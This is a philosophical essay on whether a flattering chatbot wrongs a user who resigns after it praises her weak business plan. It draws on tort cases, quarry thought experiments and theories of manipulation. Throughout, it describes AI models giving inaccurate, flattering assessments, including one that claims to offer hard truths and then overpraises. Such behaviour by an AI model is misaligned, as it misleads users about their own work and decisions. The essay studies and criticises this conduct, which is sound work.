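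In a real-life example from Tannenbaum, a woman promises to pick up her neighbour from the airport at six and leaves in plenty of time. She gets stuck on the freeway because she has forgotten the previous day's announcement that construction was about to start. The neighbour, who has no mobile phone, gives up waiting and pays for an expensive taxi. Tannenbaum thinks blame would be out of place, because reasonable people sometimes have simple lapses like this, but the driver still has to make it up to her neighbour.

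Philosophers disagree about what to call a faultless failure to meet an obligation. Adam Slavny mentions promise-breaking as a possible strict-liability wrong, meaning one that requires no fault. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that even a faultless breach infringes the promisee's right, partly because the promisor then owes compensation. Tannenbaum prefers to say that the driver neither satisfied nor violated her obligation, and so did nothing wrong. Thomas Nagel thought strict liability irrational as a moral position, though it may have uses in law.

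Much of this dispute is about what "wronging" means. If wronging someone means failing to do what you owe her, then the driver wronged her neighbour, though only slightly. Jonker's account suggests why the wrong is slight. In his view, someone who breaches a duty to you usually injures you twice, by setting back your interests and by failing to recognise them. The driver set out early, so she can hardly have failed to recognise her neighbour's interest in a lift.

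This exception is narrow. People who promise to do something choose to be answerable for doing it, which is why the driver is in a weaker position than the roofer, who only gave an assurance about how long a roof would last. The faultless Daniel promised Mara an honest reading and gave her one. Mara could not claim a strict wrong of this kind unless someone had promised her that the chatbot would be candid.

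### Whether every harm becomes a wrong

Someone who believes that wronging a person requires intent may object that, without this requirement, every harm would count as a wrong. Thomson imagined a homeowner who flips a light switch and, through a freak of the wiring, fatally electrocutes her neighbour. In Tannenbaum's version, electricians have recently upgraded and inspected the house. If the homeowner's innocent intentions don't clear her of wronging the neighbour, it may seem that nothing else could.

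A woman who harms someone by turning on a light does not wrong them if she had no reason to suspect the switch. She is not at fault, since it would have been absurd to take the switch apart every evening before using it. Requiring fault therefore avoids treating every harm as a wrong, without requiring intent. It also classifies cases better than requiring intent does. A baker who sets out to take a rival's customers by selling better bread, and succeeds, harms the rival intentionally but wrongs nobody.

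The drawback is that a great deal now depends on how much care people owe. Lewinsohn says any account of unreasonable risk must consider how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how burdensome it would be to act differently or take precautions. People will weigh these factors differently, and there is no formula for weighing them in the case of a chatbot.

It is also unclear whom a careless act wrongs. Carelessness can injure people whom nobody could have expected to be nearby. If causing harm through fault always wrongs the person harmed, those who think wronging requires intent can object that this standard still counts too many harms as wrongs.

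### Fault towards whom

The best-known discussion of this problem is the New York Court of Appeals' judgment in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928). A railway guard carelessly pushed a passenger who was boarding a moving train. The passenger dropped a package that happened to contain fireworks. They exploded and brought down a set of scales on Helen Palsgraf, standing well away from the train. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled for the railway, reasoning that the guard may have breached a duty to the passenger but had breached none to Palsgraf, because the push did not foreseeably endanger her. Judge Andrews dissented, writing that a careless act wrongs even people who merely might have been within reach of the danger.

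In *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, Slavny (2025) draws from Cardozo's reasoning the moral principle that A wrongs B only if A is at fault in relation to B. He calls this the Relational Fault Requirement. It applies to wrongs that involve fault, so broken promises may be an exception. A doesn't need to know who B is or endanger only B, but being at fault towards somebody else, or towards nobody in particular, isn't enough.

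Slavny thinks the requirement is false and argues from a series of cases. In each, Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without putting up a fence. In the simplest case, hikers often pass through, and the blast injures one of them, Bea. Ali is careless towards hikers, so he wrongs her.

In Slavny's Quarry 2 case, nobody ever passes through the quarry. A fence would have kept out paragliders, but paragliding is forbidden in the area. Cat is paragliding miles away, where it is allowed, when an unforeseeable storm carries them into the quarry just as the charge goes off. Ali had no reason to think anyone would be there, and he does not wrong Cat.

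Quarry 3 combines the two. Hikers often pass through, so Ali ought to have put up a fence. Bea is there but escapes unhurt. The storm drops Cat into the quarry, and the explosion injures Cat. Cat's presence was as unforeseeable as before, so under the Relational Fault Requirement Ali has wronged Bea at most. Slavny thinks Ali has wronged Cat too.

Slavny's main argument is about how Ali should respond. In Quarry 2, friends could fairly comfort Ali by telling him it wasn't his fault, and he should feel regret at having been the innocent cause. In Quarry 3, they couldn't say that. One might reply that Ali should feel guilty about the hikers, or about his carelessness in general, but not towards Cat. Slavny finds this hard to take seriously if one imagines Ali saying it to Cat, who has life-changing injuries. Slavny also supposes that Ali has injured another person, Delta, through no fault of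 his own, and can apologise to either Cat or Delta, but not both. It seems clear that he should apologise to Cat.

A critic could object that Ali's relation to Cat is the same in both cases, since the probability of hurting Cat and the injury itself are the same. Slavny replies that in Quarry 3, unlike in the other case, Ali injures Cat through a careless act, and that people care about this difference. Slavny himself would rather break an arm in an honest accident than in somebody's botched attempt to kill the person beside him.

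This reply counts too many harms as wrongs. Slavny's first proposal is that you wrong anyone you harm through an act that is at fault in relation to someone else, or simply at fault. He tests it on a man who blows up a priceless artefact for fun, having fenced off the site to keep people safe. Animals tear a gap in the fence, and a hiker, misled by their tracks, walks through it into the explosion. The act was wrong because it destroyed the artefact, which has nothing to do with hikers. In Quarry 4, Ali's blast hits no one, but it makes a cave half a mile away collapse, which sets off a landslide that injures Cat. Nobody could have foreseen the weakness that led to the collapse or the one that led to the landslide. Few people would say without hesitation that Ali wrongs Cat here.

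Slavny is prepared to accept the broad proposal if it excludes causal routes that are too indirect. He also offers a narrower one, on which the harm must be sufficiently similar to whatever made the act faulty. Ali should have put up a fence because the explosion might injure someone, and in Quarry 3 it does. Slavny admits that "sufficiently similar" is hard to define. It can't just mean the same type of injury, because the landslide also injures Cat's body, and it can't require that every step be foreseeable, because someone who leaves an obvious danger lying about should answer for odd accidents too. But we make comparable judgements elsewhere. Killing the intended target with a bullet that ricochets off a wall is still murder, but it isn't murder if the target jumps aside from a missed shot and lightning strikes him where he lands. The narrower proposal seems better, because the broad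 one gives people a personal complaint about faults that had no bearing on what happened to them.

Slavny argues that you can owe duties to everyone whom a storm might drop into your quarry, though this may still seem absurd, because you can respect many people's rights at once. In Slavny's example, a button kills one random person somewhere in the world. Everybody has a right that you not press it, and you respect all those billions of rights by leaving it alone. Similarly, the fence that Ali owed the hikers would have discharged his duty to Cat. Compensating a great many victims might cost more than anyone can fairly demand of Ali, but he could still apologise to all of them.

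### "I didn't know it was you"

Lewinsohn reaches the same conclusion about a victim like Cat with a different argument. He claims that Cardozo's principle already supports it when properly stated, and he calls his statement of the principle Danger Zone. Suppose you believe, or should believe, that an act creates an unreasonable risk of harming whoever has a certain property, such as being in a particular building at noon or drinking from a particular well. You then owe everyone who turns out to have that property, and no one else, a duty not to perform the act, even if you couldn't have foreseen that they would have it.

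In his main example, you carelessly do something today that will endanger everyone in a building at noon tomorrow. All your evidence indicates that Hector will be in the building then and Bertha will be across town, but Bertha ends up in the building and Hector across town. If Bertha is hurt, you can't answer her complaint by saying that you couldn't have known she would be there. Hector, who never entered the building, has no such complaint.

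Applied to Slavny's cases, the four principles give the following answers to whether the person who caused the explosion wronged the person it injured.

| Who is injured | Relational Fault Requirement | Slavny's broad proposal | Slavny's narrow proposal | Danger Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiker in a quarry that hikers use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraglider in a quarry that nobody uses | No | No | No | No |
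| Paraglider in a quarry that hikers use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraglider in a distant landslide | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Hiker near the artefact | No | Yes | No | No |

Bertha's case also counts against the idea that wronging expresses disregard towards the victim. Lewinsohn supposes that you are devoted to Bertha and took the risk to help her, so you have wronged her without slighting her interests. Disregard also doesn't determine who is wronged. A burglar who picks a house because its lights are off shows the same disregard for everyone on the street, but only one household is his victim.

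Lewinsohn argues that people's interests do not correctly identify who was wronged either. Suppose two people each had the same slight chance of being in the building. Only one turns up, but the explosion is unexpectedly large and gives both the same injuries. Danger Zone counts only the one in the building as wronged, although both people's interests faced the same risk and suffered the same setback. He concludes that social and institutional practices settle who counts as a victim, much as they settle how severely to punish an offence. Such practices vary. Maimonides taught that a victim who refuses three sincere requests for forgiveness becomes the offender himself, while in many secular communities victims may refuse indefinitely.

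Slavny agrees that the culprit wrongs a victim like Cat but denies that this depends on convention. He could say that both people in the explosion have a complaint, since the risk of an explosion is what made the act careless. This is at least as natural as saying that only one of them does. Lewinsohn's account would also leave flattered users' position uncertain, because no settled practice yet governs what they may demand and from whom. Lewinsohn allows, though, that some practices are better than others, and that people can sometimes have reason to follow a practice that doesn't yet exist if doing so may help establish it.

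Lewinsohn's argument against R. Jay Wallace's theory of moral rights applies more directly to chatbots. In his example, a man hurrying to catch a train to save his marriage leaves a spill on the marble stairs of Grand Central Station. Somebody is fairly likely to fall, but the risk to any given person is tiny. Wallace's theory measures each person's claim by the risk to that person alone, and no one's tiny risk outweighs a marriage. The theory therefore implies that whoever falls had no claim against the man, which Lewinsohn finds incredible. Suppose, similarly, that flattery leads one user in a million to give up a job she should have kept. A developer with 200 million users should expect about 200 such losses, and telling any of those users that her own risk was negligible would be a poor answer.

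*What is a Tort?*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, challenges Cardozo in a different way, by arguing that one person can owe another compensation without having wronged her. A builder searches exhaustively for the owners of a building and finds only one, Alma. He then carelessly destroys the building, and a hidden co-owner, Bessie, comes forward. He must surely compensate Bessie as well as Alma. The article argues that duties of care depend on the evidence a person has, while rights against damage depend on the facts, so the builder breached no duty to Bessie but is responsible for infringing her right.

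Slavny and Lewinsohn could both say that he wronged her too, since she was one of the building's owners, whoever they were. A variant in the article is harder for Lewinsohn to explain. A factory emits fumes that unjustifiably endanger local residents and will also damage a neighbouring field. The factory's owner has excellent but misleading evidence that whoever owns the field has agreed to the damage. He must pay for the damage even though he was not careless towards the field's owner, whoever that is. If that is correct, a company could owe a user money without having wronged her. A better test would be whether it also owed her an apology.

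### A user outside the intended audience

Mara's case does not depend on any of these disputes. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can foresee users like her without knowing who they are, just as easily as someone can foresee that hikers will come without knowing their names. If the developer was careless about flattery, it was at fault in relation to her even under the Relational Fault Requirement.

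A company usually has no better defence against the complaints of users for whom it never intended the product, because it can foresee such users without wanting them. Parents and teachers, for example, borrow pupils' logins. A case in which the developer could not foresee Mara has to be more contrived. Suppose a developer makes a tutor that comments on school essays and is available only to pupils on locked school tablets. It carelessly fails to check whether the tutor's praise matches the quality of the work, so it should expect some pupils to overrate themselves and apply for the wrong courses. A freak fault at an unrelated firm then connects Mara's business app to the tutor, and she resigns after it calls her plan excellent.

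Under the Relational Fault Requirement, the developer was at fault towards pupils, not Mara, so it has not wronged her. The verdict under Danger Zone depends on which property made people vulnerable. Lewinsohn says that if members of a club are at risk only because they are likely to be on a certain basketball court, the property that matters is being on the court. Pupils are at risk here only because they rely on the tutor's opinion of their work, and Mara relied on it too. Lewinsohn states the rule for physical damage, but the reasoning seems to carry over to savings. Slavny's narrow proposal probably gives the same result, since Mara's loss is a costlier version of the harm that made the omission careless. "You weren't supposed to be there" is a weak reply to Mara, because the check that the developer owed its pupils would have protected her at no extra expense.

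The developer's fault must still be one that Mara can complain about. Suppose it tested thoroughly for flattery and some remained, but it had trained the tutor on books it copied unlawfully. Under Slavny's broad proposal, it may have wronged Mara, because it harmed her through a wrongful act. But the complaint about the copying belongs to the books' authors, and it would be strange for Mara to demand an apology because of it.

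Whether the developer was at fault can also depend on the intended audience. Suppose the tutor was for six-year-olds learning to write their names, and the developer had good reason to think that lavish praise would only help them. The developer then had no reason to make the tutor more critical or to expect an adult with a business plan, so Mara's case would be like that of the paraglider whom the storm dropped into a quarry that nobody visits.

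## What a flattered user could complain of

People can wrong each other through carelessness, but some wrongs, such as lying, require intent. A man who misremembers a street and sends a stranger the wrong way hasn't lied to her, however careless he was. If flattery also requires intent, then strictly speaking nobody flattered Mara, and any complaint she has must be about something else.

### Flattery as counterfeit praise

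Eylon and Heyd (2008) make the case for treating flattery this way in *Flattery*. They define it by its purpose, which is to win someone's favour by praising them excessively or in an unsuitable setting. Listing a guest's degrees and prizes is proper when introducing her public lecture, but it is flattery at a private dinner. They say flattery is to compliments as lying is to assertions.

They also compare flattery with bribery. Gold coins are worth the same whether someone earns them or takes them as a bribe, but a compliment loses its value when someone uses it to win favour, even if it is true and the flatterer is a good judge. He would have said it even if it were false, as long as it was useful to him, so the listener can't learn from him whether it is true.

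This explains well why flattery is worthless, but the explanation doesn't depend on a motive. Flattery is uninformative because the user would get it whatever the work was like, and a model's praise can be like that without anybody wanting anything from the user. Suppose that one business plan in four is good. A candid reviewer calls 80% of good plans and 5% of weak ones excellent, so when this reviewer says "excellent", the chance that the plan is good rises from 25% to 84%. A flattering chatbot calls 95% of good plans and 90% of weak ones excellent, so the chance rises only to 26%. Mara learns almost nothing from the chatbot's praise, and she would learn equally little from a schemer who praised plans at the same rates. Eylon and Heyd come close to granting this in a footnote, where they say that a flatterer who doesn't know his own reasons is unreliable in a similar way.

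The flatterer's motive does add a separate grievance. Eylon and Heyd distinguish the manipulative flatterer, who deliberately flatters to get a promotion or a better grade, from the obsequious one, who craves a superior's attention and only half understands why he grovels. People respond to the manipulative flatterer with indignation, and to the obsequious one with aversion and perhaps pity. Someone who discovers that a manipulative flatterer has praised her can complain that he used her vanity as a tool. Mara can't make this complaint about anyone at the developer or the deployer. The chatbot may seem more like the obsequious flatterer, whom Eylon and Heyd don't regard as intentionally deceptive, but even he wants friendship from the person he praises.

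Their account therefore rules out only one of Mara's complaints. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon was careless can't complain of assault but may still have plenty of other complaints.

Plato, whom Eylon and Heyd take as their guide, had a wider notion of flattery. In the *Gorgias*, he counts pastry cooking as flattery because it aims at pleasure, works by guessing and ignores what is good for people, while passing for something like medicine. The cook may not realise there is anything wrong with his trade. A chatbot tuned for approval is a fair counterpart to the pastry cook. On this wider notion, the fault lies in disregarding what is good for the customer, even if nobody plans to deceive her.

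### Whose indifference

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle counts flattery as an ordinary form of manipulation, along with gaslighting, nagging and emotional blackmail. He argues that they all induce mistakes.

The flattery led Mara into a mistake, since she overrated her plan. But an honest adviser who also overrated it would have led her into the same mistake, and nobody would call him a manipulator. Noggle's theory can exclude the honest adviser because it gives weight to the influencer's intention. On that theory, as Werner (2024) describes it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a manipulator intentionally influences the other person's attitudes. The companies behind the chatbot did intend to influence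 Mara's attitudes in one way, because they wanted her to like the product. But if manipulation requires that they also intended her mistake, they did not manipulate her.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, requires less. On his account, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to make someone do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. The test is whether he would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent anything that increased use of the app, but not if they chose the reminders because they help people see why a pause would do them good.

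Klenk originally called this carelessness. He now calls it indifference, and explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the earlier word because it suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. The version of the theory in *Interpersonal Manipulation* allows for unintentional manipulation, because people can be negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons.

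It is hard to say who was indifferent in Mara's case. The rater who slightly preferred a kinder answer wasn't trying to make Mara do or feel anything. The developer was, in a general way, because it wanted people to feel satisfied with the replies and trained the model on approval to achieve that. Whether it disregarded their reasons depends on why it trained on approval. One developer might do so because it believes that people approve of sound answers, and it might test that belief and change the training where it is wrong. A more cynical developer might do so because satisfied people come back, and would continue even if every reply were empty. On Klenk's account, only the cynical developer manipulates its users, although both developers' models could send Mara the same word. A developer that cares about sound answers but tests for them badly may be negligent without being indifferent.

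The model itself is another candidate. In 2021, Klenk thought that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, since most machines could not grasp causes, let alone what counts as a reason for something. That argument is less convincing now. A current chatbot could have given Mara the strongest case against her plan if she had asked for it, so inability doesn't explain why the reasons were missing.

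In a later Cardiff University post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk takes a different approach, observing that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional. YouTube's recommendations keep people watching because the system optimises for watching, and this explanation does not require the system to have wishes. Similarly, it is no accident if a chatbot tuned for approval gives answers that people like. Some sycophancy, though, seems to come from imitating human writing, and the comparison fits that less well. Knowing what a system optimises for also does not by itself give Mara anyone to complain to. A thermostat does not care about the people in the room, but they have no grievance against it. They might have one against whoever set it to 35 degrees without caring whether anyone was inside.

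Klenk also denies that manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, and much ordinary selling is manipulative by his definition. Evidence that a developer was indifferent would therefore support Mara's complaint, but she would still have to say what the developer owed her.

### "Complacent" instead of "sycophantic"

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, think the usual vocabulary directs attention to the wrong party. Like Batzner and colleagues, they object that "sycophant" implies a motive, and they propose calling language models "complacent" instead. By this they mean that a model tends not to question what the user says, look for correcting information, or resist rewards that favour uncritical agreement. They would keep "sycophantic" for people, including developers and executives who curry favour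 with users or regulators.

Their table separates what developers are up to from how the model behaves. In condensed form, it runs as follows.

| Developers | Model | How this comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Not sycophantic | May be complacent | Well-meaning developers reward agreement and friendliness by accident, through their choice of objectives or feedback |
| Sycophantic | Complacent, and serves sycophantic aims | Developers exploit agreeable behaviour to keep users comfortable and coming back |
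| Not sycophantic | Not complacent | Developers reward correction and penalise uncritical agreement |

The top row describes unintended flattery, including Mara's case. The table omits a fourth combination, in which developers want to please users but the model keeps contradicting them, as could happen if training failed. This omission doesn't affect the main claim that the developers' motives and the model's behaviour can vary separately, and that no combination makes the model itself a sycophant.

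The new word, "complacent", helps with measurement because one can count how often a model accepts a false premise or offers a correction nobody asked for, and measure how much its answer changes when the question is reworded slightly, all without guessing at motives. But in ordinary English "complacent" also describes a human failing, a self-satisfied lack of vigilance, so it replaces one comparison with a person by another. It also fits some of the behaviour better than the rest. A model that lets Mara's sales forecast pass without comment is complacent, but the word is a weak description of calling the whole plan excellent, which adds praise that nobody required.

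Eisikovits and Turner keep the word "sycophantic" in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, an article that draws on a paper they published in February 2026. They say the word describes an AI's patterns of behaviour, not its character. If readers understand it that way, Germani and Spitale's main objection is much weaker, though Germani and Spitale could fairly reply that many readers won't.

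Calling a reply complacent rather than sycophantic doesn't change what anyone owes the user. Suppose two researchers study Mara's conversation and agree about the plan, the praise, and the company's advertising and testing, but one calls the reply sycophantic and the other calls it complacent. The company has no better excuse under one word than under the other. A complacent building inspector who approves a cracked wall can wrong the family who buy the house, and it is no defence that he never tried to please anyone. The choice of word does affect how Mara should phrase her accusation. "You flattered me" suggests a motive, so she should drop it if nobody had one. She could still say "You let this product tell people that their plans were good without checking whether it could judge them", which doesn't suggest a motive.

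Germani and Spitale want the new word to direct attention to developers and institutions. But they also hold users, educators and regulators responsible for critical engagement, and they recommend that people learn to ask balanced questions, such as whether a claim is true or false, instead of questions that invite a yes. They add that relying on users' ingenuity alone would demand too little of institutions. The advice is sensible, but a user who ignores it does not give up any claim. Patients often ask doctors leading questions ("It's only a cold, isn't it?"), and a good doctor still examines them.

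### From harms to claims

Eisikovits and Turner describe several ways sycophancy does damage. The most direct harm is to what people know. A general who asks whether a division is ready to fight needs the facts, and so does someone choosing a job or deciding whether to have surgery. Constant praise also makes it harder for people to see their own weaknesses.

Other harms concern relationships. Eisikovits and Turner argue that a person with an obliging companion never quite knows whether the companion likes her or wants something, and that this doubt spoils the conversation. They draw on Aristotle's view that the best friendships rest on trust and equality, and conclude that nobody can have such a friendship with a sycophant. Someone used to a chatbot that always agrees may also be poorly prepared for people, who disagree and are sometimes boring. The harm is also political, because democracies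 depend on citizens and officials who can recognise and report the truth. Eisikovits and Turner cite the historian Victor Davis Hanson, who attributed part of the Allies' success in the Second World War to junior officers being able to tell their superiors what was going wrong with the bombing campaigns.

The political harm gives Mara no more cause to complain than it gives her neighbours. The point about friendship applies only to users who want friendship from a chatbot, and Mara did not. The suspicion about motives fits a human flatterer better than a model. A user who knows how models work has no reason to wonder whether the model likes her, though she may wonder what the company wants. Of the harms Eisikovits and Turner describe, the damage to Mara's knowledge of her plan and her own ability best supports a complaint from her. Three claims might establish the duty that would make this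 harm a wrong.

### A claim to honest advice

Nobody has to review a stranger's business plan, but once someone offers to, the stranger is entitled to expect a real review. Because of the offer, she stops looking for other advisers and treats the answer as evidence. Daniel, the former colleague Mara asked in an earlier version of the case, could have told her he was too busy, and she might then have paid an accountant. By agreeing to read the plan, he took the accountant's place, which gave him a duty he didn't have before.

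Mara could claim that the answer should depend on the merits of the plan and not on whose plan it is. This is more workable than a claim to a correct answer, since good advisers sometimes get things wrong, or to a sincere one, which is impossible in the usual sense if a model has no beliefs for its words to match. One can test whether the answer depended on whose plan it was by giving the same model the same plan with no hint of who wrote it. If the model now lists the flaws, the product could have given Mara that assessment but did not when she said the plan was hers. If it again calls the plan excellent, it either judges plans badly or overpraises everyone's, and her complaint is that the advice was poor, whoever asked for it. The experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two answers often differ.

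Whoever made the offer would owe Mara this. That is usually the deployer, which invites users to ask its product questions and get answers. A developer that advertises its model as a good judge of business ideas also makes the offer. The raters and engineers offered her nothing, so she can't base this complaint on anything they did as individuals.

The claim is harder to establish for a general chatbot, which gives users an empty text box and a notice that it can make mistakes. Its deployer could say that it no more offers business advice than a library that lends business books. This comparison is weak because a library book doesn't tell Mara that her own plan is excellent. Deployers also make chatbots refuse some kinds of questions, so a company that lets its chatbot assess people's plans every day has arguably offered to assess them.

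The notice about mistakes helps the company less than it might seem to. Flattery errs in the direction the user hopes for, whereas a reader of the notice will naturally assume that mistakes can go either way, with some good plans marked down and some weak ones marked up. A warning that a bathroom scale's readings may vary by a kilo doesn't prepare buyers for one that always reads three kilos light. A notice that the chatbot tends to overrate users' own work would be a much better defence, although it would be at odds with offering the chatbot as a reviewer of that work.

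### A claim not to have one's judgement bypassed

Mara could also complain about how the praise worked on her. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two grounds for this complaint. On Kantian grounds, manipulation is wrong because it insults a person's dignity and fails to respect her autonomy. On welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go, it is wrong because it replaces a person's choices about her own life, which she probably knows most about, with the choices of outsiders who know less.

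Unintended flattery fits the welfarist ground badly, because no outsider wanted Mara to resign and so nobody's choice replaced hers. The Kantian ground fits better, at least where a company was indifferent to whether its product gave people good reasons. Such a company treats users' judgement as an obstacle to a high satisfaction score, even if it has no opinion about what they should do with their lives.

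Unlike the claim to advice, this claim does not depend on an offer. People have the corresponding duty to everyone they try to influence, just as they have a duty to everyone not to lie. The developer would have this duty to users because its training shapes the model's manner, and the deployer would have it where its standing instructions set the tone.

The main doubt is whether praise bypasses judgement at all. Mara read a sentence, took it as evidence, and drew a conclusion that would have been reasonable if the evidence had been good. The praise seems to have given her judgement false information rather than bypassed it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues lend this some support, since participants who thought their adviser was objective shifted their views further, as one would expect if they were weighing the reply as testimony. But Du and colleagues cite studies in which people felt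 better after computer-generated flattery, and rated it more highly, even when they recognised that it was insincere or inaccurate. Praise that works on people who don't believe it must affect them through something other than their assessment of the evidence. Both effects may occur in the same conversation, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to Mara's decision.

Suppose the chatbot lists every flaw in Mara's business plan in a warm tone, because people read criticism to the end when it is kindly put. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. On a strict reading, the tone might count as manipulative, since warmth is not a reason to believe anything about a plan. Klenk thinks this definition is too broad, because people often have good reasons for responses they haven't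 thought about. His own test handles the case better because it depends on why the designers chose the tone. If they chose it to help people take in the criticism, it helps to reveal reasons, and Mara has nothing to complain of. The tone is manipulative if they chose it because it raises satisfaction scores whatever the reply contains, even when the list of flaws is complete. Still, it would be strange for Mara to demand an apology for an accurate review in a pleasant voice, which suggests that the designers' indifference alone gives a user little to complain of unless it makes the answer worse.

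### A claim based on invited trust

A person can invite trust without offering any particular advice. A shop that calls itself a pharmacy invites people to assume that its pills are safe, and someone who buys a bad one can complain even if nobody there spoke to her. Someone who invites trust, usually because he gains from it, should take care that people can safely trust him. He has this duty because his invitation leads people to stop checking for themselves.

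Eylon and Heyd call susceptibility to flattery "the vice of a virtue" because it comes from valuing other people's honest opinions, as everyone should. The trusting person is therefore among the most exposed. She could protect herself completely only by suspecting every kind word, and she would lose a great deal by doing so. Even a careful person may be unable to detect a skilful flatterer. If users can't remove the risk without giving up too much, there is a good case for placing the burden on whoever asked for their trust.

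The duty would usually fall on the deployer, which invites the user's trust through the product's name, its advertisements and the chatbot's confident voice. A developer might owe the same duty if it trained the model to sound like a knowledgeable friend. A hobbyist who releases a bare model and warns that he doesn't know whether its opinions are any good invites almost no trust, so a user who stakes her savings on them has at most a weak complaint against him.

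The case is harder when nobody meant to invite the user's trust. Suppose Mara's deployer never advertised the chatbot as an adviser. Over several months, it helped her with letters and recipes, was always pleasant, and praised her judgement. By the time she pasted in the plan, she trusted it as she would an old colleague. The company can truthfully say that it never asked for this trust. But people can invite others without meaning to, as a shopkeeper does if he leaves the lights on and the door open after closing time. A company that designs a product for daily conversation can expect some users to come to rely on it. The flattery may also have produced part of Mara's trust, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the model somewhat more after sycophantic replies. If so, the company can hardly argue that she trusted too easily, because its product encouraged her to.

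Eylon and Heyd would probably assign some of the blame to Mara. They hold that flattery succeeds only when both sides play their part, and that both are morally responsible for the false picture that results. They point out that Israel's criminal code punishes taking a bribe twice as severely as offering one. But they have in mind kings and employers, whose power attracts flatterers, and they hold the flattered person more responsible when he is the more powerful of the two. Mara had no power over the company and no way to see how it had trained the model. If hoping to hear "excellent" made her read the reply less critically, she was partly at fault, but that doesn't cancel her complaint.

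### When the user knows, asks or benefits

All of these claims belong to Mara, so she can waive them, as she did when she asked the chatbot to pretend the plan was brilliant. Li and colleagues reach a similar verdict from their definition of sycophancy, which treats praise as excessive only if it could misguide the user. Mara knew the praise was pretend, so it could not misguide her about the plan.

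Real requests are often less clear. Suppose she writes, "Please tell me it's good. I really need to hear that." She may want comfort whether or not the plan is good, or she may want to hear that it is good only if it is. In the second case she has not agreed to be misled, and false praise would not give her what she wanted, even though it matches her words. One message may not show which she means, but the chatbot could ask, or it could comfort her and add that it has not yet assessed the plan.

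A waiver also covers only what the person had in mind. If Mara asks for pretend praise on Monday and sincerely asks on Thursday whether to resign, Monday's request doesn't apply to Thursday's answer. Similarly, a user who once chose "encouraging" from a settings menu agreed to a tone, and probably never considered whether it would apply to her medical questions.

Eisikovits and Turner recount that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and withdrew its predecessor, many subscribers complained that they had lost a warm and agreeable companion, and the company restored the old model. Wanting the model back doesn't show whether a subscriber had consented to its flattery. Some no doubt knew that it overpraised them and liked it anyway, and they have little to complain of. Others may have missed it because they believed the praise, and a person can't consent to false praise while she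 thinks it is true.

A user can know that chatbots flatter without agreeing to it, just as people who live beside a factory know that it pollutes the river, though few of them have consented. But knowing does change what Mara could complain of. If she discounts the word "excellent" as heavily as she should, it no longer misleads her, so she can't say that anyone deceived her or abused her trust. She can still say that the product offered a review and gave her nothing she could use. This is a smaller complaint, more like that of someone who buys a thermometer and notices at once that it is broken.

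Knowing that models flatter in general may also fail to protect Mara in a particular conversation. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, as Eylon and Heyd recall, the conspirator Decius boasts that Caesar, when told that he hates flatterers, agrees, "being then most flattered". A chatbot could easily do the same by telling Mara that she obviously wants hard truths, and then calling the plan excellent. That would give her a new reason to think that this chatbot isn't flattering her.

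Some philosophers hold that influence must be hidden to be manipulative, which would mean that a sufficiently clear warning ends the manipulation. Klenk rejects this view, partly because guilt trips can manipulate people who see exactly what is going on. He also thinks it wrongly steers policy towards educating the public and away from restraining manipulators. A warning about flattery seems to work more like a partial waiver. It weakens the complaint of a user who understood it and carried on despite having alternatives, but it does little to weaken the complaint of a user who had no way of telling which replies it applied to.

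A benefit has a similar effect only if someone could foresee it, which rules out Mara's later luck with the office block. It's different if she has already signed the lease, opens in the morning and can't sleep. A list of flaws she can't fix before nine o'clock would do her no good, and a few generous words might get her through the day. Under Frick's test of whether she could permissibly and rationally have refused, encouragement seems not to wrong her here, because refusing it would be foolish. But "You've prepared for this, and you can deal with problems as they come up" would help her just as much as "The plan is excellent", without being false. The welfarist argument against manipulation also applies, because a company is badly placed to know which of its users are better off with a comforting falsehood.

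Consent removes the complaint when the user understands that the praise isn't an assessment, chooses it freely, and has not since asked a serious question that falls outside what she agreed to. Her consent doesn't waive anyone else's complaint. Suppose Mara asks for a glowing review as a joke, and her sister finds the printout and lends Mara £10,000 because of it. The sister agreed to nothing, but the deployer made her no offer and gave the praise as part of a game. Her complaint is more naturally against Mara, if Mara saw her reading the review and kept quiet.

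## Whether the model itself can wrong the user

Mara's complaints so far have been about the deployer and the developer, but it was the chatbot that told her that her plan was excellent. People who feel let down by a conversation usually blame whoever they were talking to. If a language model can owe its users candour, it may have wronged Mara even if everyone at both companies did nothing wrong. If it can't owe anyone anything, she can complain only about people and organisations.

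### What it takes to owe a duty

A patch of ice can injure a pedestrian without doing anything wrong, because it doesn't act. A lion that kills a gazelle does act, but it has no notion of right and wrong, so nobody thinks it acted wrongly. A schoolchild who punches a classmate has acted wrongly, although adults don't hold her fully responsible. A typical adult who throws the same punch has acted wrongly and is also to blame.

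Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, uses cases like these to distinguish agents, moral agents and blameworthy agents. Agents act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Moral agents also have moral concepts, so they can avoid doing something because it is unfair, and others can reasonably expect them to meet moral standards. To be blameworthy, they must also be able to recognise moral reasons as moral reasons, understand why they matter, and control their conduct accordingly. Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so on this view a model without feelings could still be a moral agent.

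| | Acts intentionally | Can act wrongly | Can be blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of ice | No | No | No |
| Lion | Yes | No | No |
| Schoolchild | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |

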